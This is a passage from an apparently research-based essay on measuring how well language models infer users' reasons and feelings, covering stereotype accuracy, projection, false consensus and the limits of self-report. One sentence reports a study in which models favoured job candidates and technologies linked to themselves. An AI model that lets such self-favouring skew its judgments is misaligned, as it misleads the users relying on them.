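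The authors' labels do not necessarily report what they felt, because the question was about the emotions a post expressed. Someone who writes a cheerful announcement on a miserable day can correctly tick "joy". Li and colleagues treat the labels as reports of private states, but an author labelling a post up to a year old may partly be rereading it as anyone else would. That should have made the labels easier for outsiders to guess. But many authors ticked "neutral" for posts in which readers could find signs of emotion, and one who introduced a pet dove in a few plain words ticked "love", "excitement" and "optimism".

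In both studies, the models beat or equalled strangers who had little reason to try very hard. Li and colleagues paid readers two dollars to label five to ten posts, which took about eight to ten minutes, and Oded and colleagues tested students. Neither study included a friend of the author or an experienced therapist. The models in Li and colleagues' study are now old, though, and current ones would probably do at least as well.

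Models look better on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, six models scored well above the human average on five such tests. But each question has a fixed correct answer that doesn't come from a user's description of their own state of mind. A model can do well by knowing how people generally feel in a given situation, but it couldn't work out from that alone that our tenant was thinking about her deposit.

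### What people lose when they have only text

All of these tasks consist mostly or entirely of text, which language models handle best, while people are used to having a voice and a face as well. Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment gives an idea of how much people lose without them. Students who guessed thoughts and feelings from the full video averaged 9.06 out of 32 points, and those who heard only the sound averaged 8.86. Those who read the transcript averaged 6.12, and those who watched the video without sound averaged 4.15. Removing the picture made almost no difference, but removing the voice as well lowered the average score by nearly a third.

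Comparing people with a text-only model on transcripts therefore puts the people at a disadvantage. This can't fully explain Oded and colleagues' result, because some of their students watched the videos. But a model's success with transcripts is weak evidence of how it would compare with someone who was in the room.

The missing voice is less of an objection in typed chat. A transcript of speech leaves out the speaker's tone, but the tenant typed her messages to the chatbot, so a person reading over her shoulder would have had little more to go on than the model did.

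The reports may also be easier to guess from words than from other cues. Ickes's targets hear themselves talking when they watch the recording, and Hall and Schmid Mast note that this could influence what they write down, making their reports easier to match for a perceiver who concentrated on the words. They consider this unlikely but can't rule it out. The same could happen in ThoughtTrace, where users typed their reasons directly below the message they were explaining. Some may have paraphrased the message when they couldn't recall a separate thought, which would make their reports easy for a model to guess.

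### Some users are easier to read than others

A score also depends on whose thoughts the model has to guess. In Zaki and colleagues' study, perceivers moved a slider to track a speaker's feelings. The speakers had first filled in a questionnaire about how visible their emotions were to other people, and perceivers were more accurate with speakers who described themselves as expressive (correlation .21). Perceivers had also answered questions about how strongly they share other people's emotions. These answers alone barely predicted accuracy (.04), and they made a difference only when the speaker was expressive. For the least expressive quarter of speakers, the average correlation between the perceiver's ratings and the speaker's was .34, compared with .47 overall.

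An effect of .21 is modest, and in the comparison by Ickes, Buysse and colleagues, perceivers differed more than targets did when everyone watched the same tape. But differences between users can still distort a comparison between models if each model gets different users. Two equally good models might both average 3.4 with users who explain themselves and 2.4 with users who don't. If four fifths of the first model's users explain themselves and only one fifth of the second's do, the models will average 3.2 and 2.6. That gap of 0.6 comes entirely from the users, and it is larger than any between the three models in Jin and colleagues' test.

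Researchers can fix this by having all the models, and any people they are compared with, guess about the same users. They can then compare the guessers user by user, so that a hard user lowers everyone's score. They should also look beyond the overall average, since one model may be better with talkative users and another with terse ones. Similarly, Zaki and colleagues found that more empathic perceivers had an advantage only with expressive speakers. Ten thoughts from one user are also not equivalent to one thought from each of ten users, because a user who is hard to read may be hard to read every time. Treating ThoughtTrace as 10,174 independent tests would make small differences between models look more certain than they are.

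All this rules out comparing scores from different studies. The models' average of 2.93 for reasons is 48% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, while Hall and Schmid Mast's transcript readers earned 19% of the possible points. These figures don't show that models are more than twice as good as people, because the transcript readers were students guessing about strangers who were arguing over films, and human coders marked their answers by a different rule.

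### Better than people and still often wrong

Li and colleagues' models outperformed people at telling what an author felt, with an F1 of .40 against .32. This is consistent with their conclusion that neither models nor people can do so reliably, because even .40 is low.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues' readers chose from a list of emotions, and Oded and colleagues' participants judged the emotional state of a person who had set out to tell an emotional story. Jin and colleagues' models had to explain in words why someone had typed a particular message, and many of those messages contained very little information. In one conversation, after the assistant had sent an empty reply, the user's entire message was "what". The reports differ too. An author who ticks the emotions a post expresses describes something at least partly in the text, but users who explain why they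 sent a message may well mention things they left out of it.

Nobody has shown that models do worse than people at guessing users' reasons. Zhu and colleagues made the closest comparison on goals, a small one in which GPT-4 matched human designers. Judging by that result and the two studies of emotion, people reading ThoughtTrace conversations would probably also score low, perhaps lower than the models.

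Researchers could easily test how well people do on this task by showing them a few hundred of the conversations, cut off at the same points, and asking for one sentence about the user's reason. Coders could then score the people's and models' guesses together without knowing which came from people. If people averaged around 2.5 on the same scale, the models' 2.93 would be fairly good by comparison, and an assistant would mostly have to ask users more questions to understand them better. If people averaged 4, the conversations would contain a good deal of information that the models were missing, and better models might learn to find it.

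## How much of a score comes from knowing people in general

A model can match users' reports fairly well without any information about a particular user. Suppose three people each use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, then rate two goals from 1 to 7. For all three people, a model guesses 5 for the first goal and 3 for the second.

| Goal | User A | User B | User C | Users' average | Guess for everyone |
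|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish quickly | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Learn how it works | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Over the six ratings, the guesses correlate with the reports at .58. All of this correlation comes from the general tendency of people with a broken spreadsheet to mostly want to get it over with. The model would have given the same answer about anyone, and it got user C's priorities backwards.

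Stereotype accuracy is psychologists' term for the part of a score that comes from knowing what people in general, or people of a certain kind, tend to think. Distinctive accuracy is the part that comes from knowing how a particular person differs from the average. We can separate the two here by subtracting each goal's average from the ratings. The users' reports become +1, +1 and −2 for finishing quickly, and −1, −1 and +2 for learning. The model's guesses all become 0, so they no longer vary and can't correlate with the reports.

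A second model might guess 5, 5 and 2 for finishing quickly and 3, 3 and 6 for learning. Its guesses average 4 for both goals, so they don't reflect that users care more about finishing. But they capture exactly how the three users differ, and they correlate with the reports at .82. A researcher couldn't tell from either model's correlation alone which kind of knowledge produced it.

### Cronbach's four components

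Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, worked out the algebra of this problem a year before the critique that discredited early research on empathy. In tests like Dymond's, a judge predicts another person's answers, and Cronbach complained that psychologists were content to define empathy as whatever such tests measure. He showed that each of the judge's errors has four parts:

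y − x = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳₚ − ȳ) − (x̄ₚ − x̄)] + [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)] + (y′ − x′)

Here y is the guess and x is the person's answer. A bar marks an average: ȳ is the average of all the guesses, ȳₚ the average guess for one person and ȳᵢ the average guess for one item. The last bracket compares what remains of the guess and the answer once these averages have been taken out. If one squares the errors and averages them over everybody, the four parts add up exactly to the total. For the two models above, the squared errors per user are as follows:

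| Component | What the judge has to know | First model's error | Second model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | How high people's ratings are overall | 0 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher ratings than others | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items people rate higher on average | 0 | 2 |
| Differential accuracy | Who rates an item higher or lower than those averages suggest | 4 | 0 |

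A judge can do well on some of these without any insight into people. In one study Cronbach discusses, group leaders were better than other members at predicting what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. Cronbach pointed out that the leaders may have done better only because they kept their guesses in the right range.

In another study, judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated at .73 with the true figures and the poorest judges' at .56. After the researchers told all the judges how hard a few of the items were, the correlations rose to .77 and .73, so a few facts about the population removed most of the difference between good and poor judges.

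Psychologists now often use a simpler version, the social accuracy model, which predicts each guess from two things:

guess = b₀ + b₁ × (report − item average) + b₂ × item average + error

The coefficient b₁ measures distinctive accuracy, and b₂ measures stereotype accuracy, which this literature calls normative accuracy. The first model has a b₁ of 0 and a b₂ of 1, and the second has the reverse.

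### Scoring guesses against the wrong person

These equations need ratings. When users describe their thoughts in their own words, as our tenant did, there is no average to subtract. A researcher can instead score each guess against a report that it was not made for. The result is the mismatched-user baseline, and the gain from knowing the individual is

gain = average score against the user's own report − average score against other users' reports

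Ickes used a correction of this kind in his 1990 study, and Lewis, Hodges and colleagues extended it in *Reading Between the Minds*. They showed 161 students videos of 14 women talking about recently having their first child, and asked them to guess what each woman was thinking at four points. The guesses scored an average of 24.22 out of 100.

Coders then marked some of the guesses against the wrong thoughts. The guesses averaged 16.54 against other mothers' thoughts and 20.34 against the same mother's thoughts at a different moment. So about 16.5 of the 24.2 points came from knowing what new mothers tend to think, 3.8 from knowing the particular mother, and 3.9 from knowing what was on her mind just then.

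The two smaller figures are uncertain. Each baseline used only 192 pairs, and the difference between the baselines was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the last 3.9 points could also be due to chance. But Lewis and colleagues' main conclusion, that stereotype accuracy made up most of the score, seems sound.

Zhu and colleagues report no such baseline for their guesses about product users' goals, and neither do Jin and colleagues for ThoughtTrace. Zhu and colleagues had a hint that they needed one. To explain why longer comments hadn't led to better guesses, they suggested that much of the information might be coming from the guessers' prior knowledge. (They also thought that even the longest comments might have contained too little to help.)

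Calculating a baseline requires no new participants, but the researcher has to decide whose reports to use. A guess about why a user wants a workout plan will almost certainly get a 1 if it is scored against the thoughts of someone planning a trip to Paris. The guess would then seem specific to the user even if it were based only on the message being about exercise. Scoring it against the reports of other people who asked for workout plans is much stricter. Zhu and colleagues' 24 comments fall into three groups of eight, on house cleaning, travel and digital entertainment, so they could compare the owner of the portable charger with other travellers.

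The models' guesses about reasons in ThoughtTrace averaged 2.93 on a scale that starts at 1. If the same guesses averaged 2.7 when scored against the reports of other users who had made similar requests, only 0.23 of the 1.93 points above the minimum would depend on anything particular to the user.

A baseline is even more important for guesses about users' reactions, because nearly three quarters of the reactions were plain approval. Most of the others were complaints about relevance (11.9% of all reactions), presentation (6.4%) or scope (6.1%). A model that always guessed approval would be right most of the time. Its accuracy would also rise during a conversation, as if it were learning about the user, because approval rose from 67% of reactions early in a conversation to 79% later on.

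To see how much this uniformity helped the models, one could score a single sentence, such as "I was happy with this because it was clear and gave me what I asked for", against every reaction. If its average score came close to the models' 2.54, there would be little reason to think that the models had inferred individual users' reactions.

### Why stereotyped guesses are often right

Lewis and colleagues also asked coders how typical of a new mother each thought and each guess was. The coders rated the thought that a newborn is exhausting and leaves no time for oneself 3.71 out of 4, and one mother's sadness that her old self had disappeared 1.71. Students whose guesses were more stereotyped were more accurate, mostly because so many of the thoughts were stereotyped too. For very typical thoughts, the statistical model predicted a score of about 35 for a highly stereotyped guess and 18 for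 an unusual one. For unusual thoughts, it still predicted a slightly higher score for the stereotyped guess, 25 against 21.

New mothers are a favourable case, since people know a lot about them and think well of them. But more stereotyped guesses were also more accurate in Hodges and Kezer (2021), *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, in which 326 White American students guessed the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Hodges and Kezer had predicted that the students' stereotypes would be hostile and wrong, and so would lower their accuracy. They suggest that the stereotypes may have been less negative than they had assumed, so their study doesn't show what happens when a stereotype is badly wrong.

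Cronbach's algebra explains why staying close to the average can pay. Take his example of a teacher who estimates her pupils' IQs. IQs have a standard deviation of about 16, which is roughly how far a typical pupil is from the average. If the teacher gets the class average right, her average squared error is

error = s² + 16² − 2 × r × s × 16

where s is the standard deviation of her estimates and r is their correlation with the true IQs. Suppose r is .40, so that she has some real insight into her pupils. If she spreads her estimates as widely as the true IQs, her error is 307. If she ignores her insight and gives every pupil the class average, it falls to 256. She does best, with an error of 215, by letting her estimates vary only .40 times as much as the IQs do. Someone with weak evidence about individuals should therefore treat them as nearly alike, and can do worse than a person who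 knows nothing about them by taking that evidence too seriously.

### Do language models guess the average person?

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a real version of the spreadsheet example in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. They took 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and had seven models answer the same questions. At first they gave the models no information about the respondents, so each model's answers were the same for everyone. These answers still correlated with individual people's answers at .34 to .60 on average.

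The models then received a profile of each person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. This improved the match for five of the seven models. GPT-5.1 rose from .58 to .61, and the best result in the study was .62. On its own, that .62 is weak evidence of personalization, because Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had reached .60 without a profile or any other way to tell people apart.

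Zhong and colleagues argue that the profiles helped by making the models stereotype. For each person, they checked whether the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of the person's demographic group. The same comparison among real people gives about 50%. With profiles, GPT-5.1's answers were closer in 81% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 83%. They also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. In five of the models, the tendency towards people's real groups was stronger than chance for all six characteristics, so these models were using the profile.

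It is less clear that they were doing anything wrong. A profile of this kind contains only group memberships, and Cronbach's argument implies that a sensible guesser with so little evidence should stay closer to the average than real people do. Fifty percent is therefore a fair description of how people vary but the wrong standard for a guesser. It would be more troubling if a model kept guessing the group average after the user had told it something that set them apart.

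Zhong and colleagues tried to test this by replacing the profile with a conversation. All seven models moved away from the group averages, and GPT-5.1's figure fell from 81% to 32%. But its correlation with people's own answers also fell, from .61 to .54 after conversations about careers and .57 after conversations about investment. One likely reason is that GPT-5 wrote the users' side of these conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they could contain little about what the real respondents valued. A smaller check with 80 real conversations measured how far the models' answers were from group averages, but not whether they were closer to the users' own.

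*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) reports similar evidence for emotions, using 1,200 short accounts of personal events. Each account's writer and five readers had chosen an emotion for it and rated 21 features of the event, such as how sudden it was. GPT-4 did the same. On 20 of the 21 features, it agreed more with the readers' average than with the writer. For suddenness, agreement was .77 with the readers and .55 with the writer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's choice of emotion also matched the most common choice among readers better than it matched the writer's. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 judges events from the standpoint of an average observer.

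Part of this gap is probably statistical. Averaging five people's ratings removes much of their individual noise, but the author's rating comes from one person. Almost any careful rater would therefore agree better with the average. Comparing how well GPT-4 and the readers predicted the authors' own ratings is more informative. The readers' average also agreed with the authors at .55 on suddenness, and GPT-4 matched or beat that average on six of the 21 features. GPT-4 was thus nearly as good at predicting the authors' ratings as the average of five readers. It mostly missed the same things the readers did, presumably because the authors hadn't written them down.

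*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), an earlier study of personality, also found that models' guesses resembled outside observers' ratings. GPT-4's estimates of 68 people's traits had an average correlation of .28 with ratings by their Facebook friends, nearly as high as the .30 correlation between the people's own ratings and their friends' ratings. For conscientiousness, the models' estimates and the friends' ratings agreed more with each other than either did with the person's own ratings. But friends know someone as an individual, so matching their ratings is different from guessing the average for people in general.

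The small variation in models' answers is better evidence that they rely on typical cases. Tak and Gratch also had GPT-4 rate 200 invented stories, each written to suggest one of 20 emotions. A classifier that used ten of GPT-4's ratings of a story identified the intended emotion 94.5% of the time. With people's ratings, it was right 45.8% of the time, because people disagreed about what the characters would feel. GPT-4 was in effect a single rater, which accounts for some of the difference. But *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) also found that eight other models' ratings varied less across scenarios than people's did. Asking the models to judge someone else's emotions changed some of their ratings, but the ratings still varied less than people's.

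### When a test should credit general knowledge

Guesses based on general knowledge of people can still be useful. If most people who ask for a politer letter want to avoid a quarrel, an assistant that assumes so will serve most of them well. But the mismatched-user baseline gives such guesses little credit. When two tenants both want to keep the peace, a guess that they do is true of both, so it scores as well against the wrong tenant's report as against the right one's, and the gain is zero.

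Whether to subtract the baseline depends on what the score is for. A company choosing which model should answer first-time users needs the full score, since those users don't care whether a good guess came from insight or from statistics. Tak and Gratch similarly think that a model that writes stories should follow general perceptions of emotion, while one used for personal therapy has to track what the individual really feels.

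Only distinctive accuracy supports the claim that a model understands a particular user, or that remembering past conversations helps it do so. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* proposes that people who try hard to judge someone accurately will pick up more of what is unusual about that person, but that their judgments will match the average person less closely. If a model behaved the same way, its total score might not change even though its distinctive accuracy had improved. A simple test would be to give the model the user's own history, then another user's history, and see whether its guesses about the user get worse.

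Such a test needs users who come back. Lewis and colleagues describe earlier research that found people judge new acquaintances largely by what they know of people in general, and rely less on that knowledge as they get to know the person. ThoughtTrace has two short sessions per person, which gives a model little time to learn how someone differs from other users.

Even when a model deserves full credit for general knowledge, an average over all users doesn't show which users it misjudges. In the spreadsheet example, the first model's squared error is 2 for user A, 2 for user B and 8 for user C, and it would be just as wrong about C the next time. To find such differences, researchers can have coders rate how typical each user's report is, as Lewis and colleagues did with the mothers' thoughts, and then score typical and unusual reports separately.

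## When the guess reflects the guesser's own outlook

A model might guess that our tenant wants to stay on good terms with her landlord because most people who ask for a politer letter do. It might also guess this because it would give the same answer if asked what it would want from such a letter itself. Psychologists call this second approach projection, or assumed similarity. The guess about the tenant is equally wrong either way, but relying on the average gives wrong guesses about unusual people, while projection gives wrong guesses about people who differ from the model, and those could be most people.

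Projection also produces many correct guesses. When perceiver and target happen to agree, the perceiver can describe the target's thoughts accurately without learning anything about the target.

### Why guessing from oneself often works

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, gave participants short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a professor lets the class vote on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three who share a grade. Participants said which option they would choose and estimated how many others would do the same. Those who chose an option tended to think it was more common than those who rejected it did. Participants also saw someone who shared their choice as ordinary, and thought the opposite choice revealed something about a person's character.

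Some of this is sensible, even though it looks like an error. Suppose a student has no idea how the class will vote and considers every split equally likely. After learning one vote, the student should estimate that option's share at two thirds, by Laplace's rule. If the only vote each student knows is their own, a reasonable student who prefers working alone will estimate its share at two thirds, and an equally reasonable student who prefers the other option will estimate it at one third, a difference of 33 percentage points.

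Krueger and Clement (1994) make a similar point about judgements of many opinions at once. More people hold popular opinions than unpopular ones, almost by definition, so one person's opinions tend to correlate with how common each opinion is. People who estimate from their own opinions are therefore more likely to rank the opinions roughly correctly by popularity.

How much someone should project depends on the target. In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) had people predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. He worked out how much weight each participant should have put on their own attitudes, given what else they seemed to know about the target. The share who had projected too much was 63% for consumers, 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Across all three targets, 65%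 of participants would have been more accurate if they had projected more.

Some of these people already overestimated how much the target agreed with them, yet would still have guessed more accurately by relying more on their own attitudes. Hoch attributes this to trouble finding other information about the target and using it consistently. A bias can therefore be worth keeping if the perceiver has nothing better to replace it with.

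### Imagining the other person's view, or asking for it

In 25 experiments, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018, *Perspective Mistaking*) found no consistent evidence that imagining yourself in another person's position, the usual advice for avoiding projection, makes your guesses about that person more accurate. They also described tests of this advice to 336 people, and 68% expected it to improve accuracy.

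One experiment shows that the advice to imagine being the other person can reduce projection without improving accuracy. People predicted how far their partner would agree with 21 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Among those who used no particular strategy, predictions correlated at .57 with their own opinions and at .48 with their partner's. Among those who imagined being their partner, the correlations were .37 and .46.

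Telling people to imagine being the other person often didn't reduce projection. When Eyal and colleagues repeated the experiment, couples who imagined being their partner projected slightly more than the others (.43 against .36). Across eight experiments on preferences and opinions, the average reduction in projection was small enough to be due to chance.

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples and added another strategy. Some predictors spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements before guessing how the partner would rate them. Others spent the same time writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view.

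| What the predictor did first | Correlation of guesses with the partner's reports | Correlation of guesses with the predictor's own opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | .50 | .35 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life | .39 | .37 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | .65 and .66 | .49 and .44 |
| Asked about all the statements | .81 | .53 |

With about 21 couples in each group, the drop from .50 to .39 is uncertain, but the benefit of asking is clear. Asking helped only with the statements the couples had discussed, because the list was made up of statements whose answers are only weakly related. Some of the .81 also reflects memory. Predictors judged their own accuracy poorly. On average they thought they had got 13.7 of the 20 ratings exactly right, when they had got 6.2, and those who had asked were about as confident as those who hadn't.

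The same may hold for language models. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 imagine a product user's situation before guessing the user's goals, its guesses didn't improve overall. A chatbot can also ask the tenant what the letter is for.

In the last column of the table, predictors who had asked about everything had the least need to rely on their own opinions, yet their guesses resembled those opinions most. Partners probably agree about a lot, so an accurate guess about one's partner will often be close to one's own view. Predictors also gave their own opinions last, and what they had just heard may have influenced them. Resemblance between a guess and the guesser's own answer is therefore not enough to show projection. A test for projection has to measure how closely the guess follows the guesser's answer after controlling for the target's report.

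### The truth and bias model

Tessa West and David Kenny set out a way of doing this in *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment* (2011). For projection, their equation is

guess − R̄ = b₀ + t × (report − R̄) + b × (own answer − Ō) + error

Here R̄ is the average report and Ō is the average of the perceiver's own answers. The coefficient t, which West and Kenny call the truth force, measures how much guesses rise and fall with the target's reports when the perceiver's own answers stay the same. The bias force, b, measures how much guesses rise and fall with the perceiver's own answers when the reports stay the same. The constant b₀ is the directional bias, the average guess minus the average report. If a model's guesses about how much users value politeness average 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the users' reports average 4.5, b₀ is 1. The error covers everything else that affects a guess.

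Psychologists had already separated accuracy from bias in this way in studies of couples. Kenny and Acitelli (2001), in *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner in a close relationship*, studied 238 dating and married couples and found that people's perceptions of their partner were both accurate and biased towards their own answers. The bias was considerably stronger than the accuracy, especially on questions about the relationship itself. A later study of 107 couples, *Accuracy and bias in perceptions of relationship authenticity* (2020), found no accuracy in judgements of how much a partner disliked deception, only a strong tendency to assume that the partner felt the same way. If people who dislike deception tend to have partners who also dislike it, such judgements could still match the partner's answers fairly well.

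These researchers compared many couples, and each perceiver had their own answer. That design doesn't work with a single language model. If the model's own answer to a question is the same whichever user it is guessing about, that answer can't explain why its guesses differ between users. Projection would appear only in b₀, as guesses that are on average too close to the model's own answer. To estimate b, a researcher needs many questions, so that the model's own answers vary.

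Suppose, then, that one user rates the importance of 100 different things in an assistant's replies. The model guesses each rating and also gives its own. Guesses and reports correlate at .55, which sounds respectable. But the guesses correlate at .80 with the model's own answers, and those correlate at .50 with the user's reports. After putting all three on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1, we get

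t = (.55 − .80 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .15 / .75 = .20

b = (.80 − .55 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .525 / .75 = .70

The model's own answers thus carry three and a half times as much weight as the user's reports. The weights also show where the score came from:

.55 = .20 + .70 × .50

The model got .35 of its .55 score by guessing answers close to its own for a user who happens to share many of them. If it had ignored the user and submitted its own answers as guesses, it would have scored .50.

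Now take a second user, whose reports correlate with the model's own answers at only .10. If the model forms its guesses in the same way, with the same weights and as much random error, its score falls to about .29. The model is no worse at drawing inferences about this user, but it has lost most of what agreement with the user added to its score.

These estimates need a lot of data. With 100 ratings, the standard error of the .20 estimate is about .07, but with ten it is about .25, which is too large to tell whether the model used any information about the user. ThoughtTrace has only about ten thoughts per person, so researchers would have to pool many users. They would also need a judge to score the model's own written answers by comparing them with both the guess and the report.

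### What is a model's own answer?

Psychologists find out what a perceiver thinks by asking. Researchers can ask a model too, but its reply may depend on small details of the prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured job candidates and technologies linked to whichever model they "momentarily thought" they were. A line in the prompt about the model's identity could therefore change the answers that a researcher records as the model's own views. Some questions, such as those about a landlord, also make little sense when put to a model because it doesn't have one.

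Another option is to ask the model the question without mentioning a user. Zhong and colleagues did this with the World Values Survey, asking each model 20 times and taking its most common answer to each question. Different models gave similar answers, with correlations of .59 to .93 between models. The models' answers also matched individual people's answers moderately well, so the .50 in our example is realistic. But such a reply doesn't show whether the model is giving its own preference or describing what people usually say.

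A researcher can also look for tendencies that training has left in a model's choices. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models that received no explicit instructions consistently chose the option with the highest expected gain. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models are more inclined to cooperate than people are. A model that projected this tendency onto users would readily guess that a tenant wants peace with her landlord, even if it answered, when asked, that it had no preference.

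These tendencies vary by task and model. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a large set of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A researcher who wants to know whether a model projects its attitude to risk onto users should therefore measure that attitude in the same model and on the same choices.

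The model's own answer, given without a user, is probably the most practical choice for the truth and bias equation. The researcher should ask for it in a fresh conversation, with the same standing instructions as when the model guesses. A model that has read the user's messages may adapt its own answer to them. Users can also adopt the model's view during a conversation, and then their reports will agree with its own answers for a reason the equation doesn't include.

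### Telling projection from an estimate of the average user

In our example, a weight of .70 on the model's own answers suggests strong projection only if those answers differ from the average user's. If they are close, the model may have been guessing the average.

One remedy is to add the average user's rating of each item to the equation. Suppose these averages correlate at .60 with our user's reports, .80 with the model's own answers and .85 with its guesses. The weight on the model's own answers then drops from .70 to .33, and the weight on the average is .55. The weight on the user's reports falls to only .05, because most of what looked like insight into this user was also knowledge of people in general.

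The more closely the model's own answers match the average user's, the less reliably a regression can separate their effects on its guesses, so it helps to choose items on which the two differ. Suppose a model's own answers favor responses without headings, while most users say they like headings. If it guesses that user after user wants no headings, it is projecting. If it guesses that they want headings, it is relying on the average, or perhaps inferring what each user wants.

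The model may also be wrong about what most users want. A researcher can ask it separately what it would want, what most users would want and what this user wants. If it wrongly estimates that most users share its preferences, its guess about this user will match that estimate, and it will seem not to be projecting even though it projected its preferences onto most users. Ross and colleagues' stories test for this mistake.

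A more direct check is to change the model's own answer and see whether its guesses change. One could train two copies of a model to prefer opposite things and have both guess about the same users. If their guesses consistently differed in the direction of each copy's preference, that would suggest projection, since the users and their average would be the same for both. This result wouldn't be conclusive, because a copy trained on text that praises blunt letters may also learn that people like them.

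### False consensus in language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tried a simple version of this. They gave Ross and colleagues' four stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and had the models play 40 student characters who differed in name, gender and nationality. They first let the models choose freely, but the answers were too one-sided to use. GPT-4, for instance, chose to write the term paper alone for all 40 characters. So they assigned the model a choice instead and asked it what percentage of people would agree.

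When Claude's character had chosen to work alone, Claude estimated on average that 60% of people would do the same. When the character had chosen the team, the average estimate was 40%, and the two sets of estimates didn't overlap. GPT-4's estimates barely changed with the character's choice in this story (60.0% and 59.7%), but they did change in the other three. Each of the four models showed the effect in three of the four stories. The effect was generally smaller than in people, although Choi and colleagues could compare it only with published human averages.

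This is evidence that an answer attributed to a model can influence its estimates of what others think. It is weaker evidence that models project their own outlook, because the answer came from the researchers and the model may have taken it as a hint. Choi and colleagues say they also found the effect when models chose freely, in cases where a model had picked both options often enough to compare. One model with its randomness turned off answered for all 40 characters, so they are not equivalent to 40 participants.

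A gap of 20 points isn't clearly irrational either. By Laplace's rule, two students who voted differently and knew only their own votes would give estimates 33 points apart. But this reasoning suits a student better than a model, because a student's vote is one vote from the class. A model isn't a member of the public, and its preferences partly reflect what its developers trained it to say, so researchers would need to check whether they are a good guide to other people's.

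The stories have also been in the psychological literature since 1977, and a model may have learned from it what result to expect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) examines classic psychological effects in language models with this kind of contamination in mind. New stories would reduce this risk. Choi and colleagues' models were also estimating the opinion of the general public. Asking a model about a particular person, and giving it a conversation with that person to work from, would be more relevant to user modelling.

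### Do models expect people to be as rational as they are?

Suppose someone can have $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100. The coin toss is worth $50 on average, so a person who maximises expected value would take it, but many people would rather have the $40. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with a large collection of human decisions. GPT-4o and the other models tested overestimated how rational people are, both when simulating people's choices and when predicting them.

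Later work found similar results, with some complications. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models in place of the participants in experiments on business decisions, and on average the models came closer to the optimal decision than people had. In one experiment, participants forecast the next day's demand for a product. The researchers measured how far each forecast moved towards the latest sales figure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). When demand was stable, the best response was 0 and people averaged .59. When it was unstable, the best response was .94 and people averaged .89.

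The models were more rational than people on average across these experiments, but in this one all of them simply reacted less than people did. That made them more rational when demand was stable, but people were already reacting too little when demand was unstable, so there the models were further from the best response.

The same tendency seems to appear in strategic games. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports that AI systems overestimate people's strategic sophistication.

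Projection would explain these results, since reasoning models tend to maximise expected gains when making their own choices. But people also expect others to act more rationally than they actually do, and Liu and colleagues found that models' inferences about someone from that person's past decisions correlated highly with people's inferences. Models may instead have learned this expectation from what people write about each other, in which case they would hold it whatever they chose themselves.

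The results of Bini and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two. If advanced models now make human-like choices in some tasks, researchers can ask the same models to predict what people will choose in those tasks. The predictions should have become more human-like along with the models' own choices if the models are projecting. If the models choose as people do but still predict that people will calculate, they are not projecting.

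## What users cannot say about their own goals

Suppose our tenant's chatbot shows suggested requests under the text box, including "Make this more polite". She pastes in her letter and asks for a politer version. When a researcher asks her why, she writes that she doesn't want to give her landlord an excuse to keep the deposit. She is sincere, and she does want the deposit. But without the suggestion she might have sent the letter as it was, and it may never occur to her that the suggestion influenced her.

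In that case, her report is wrong about why she asked. How often this happens depends on how well people know their own minds, which psychologists have debated for decades.

### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no, and most seemed to find the question alarming.

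In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. Some of these explanations were probably true, since half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. Even for the others, the reason they gave may have been part of the explanation.

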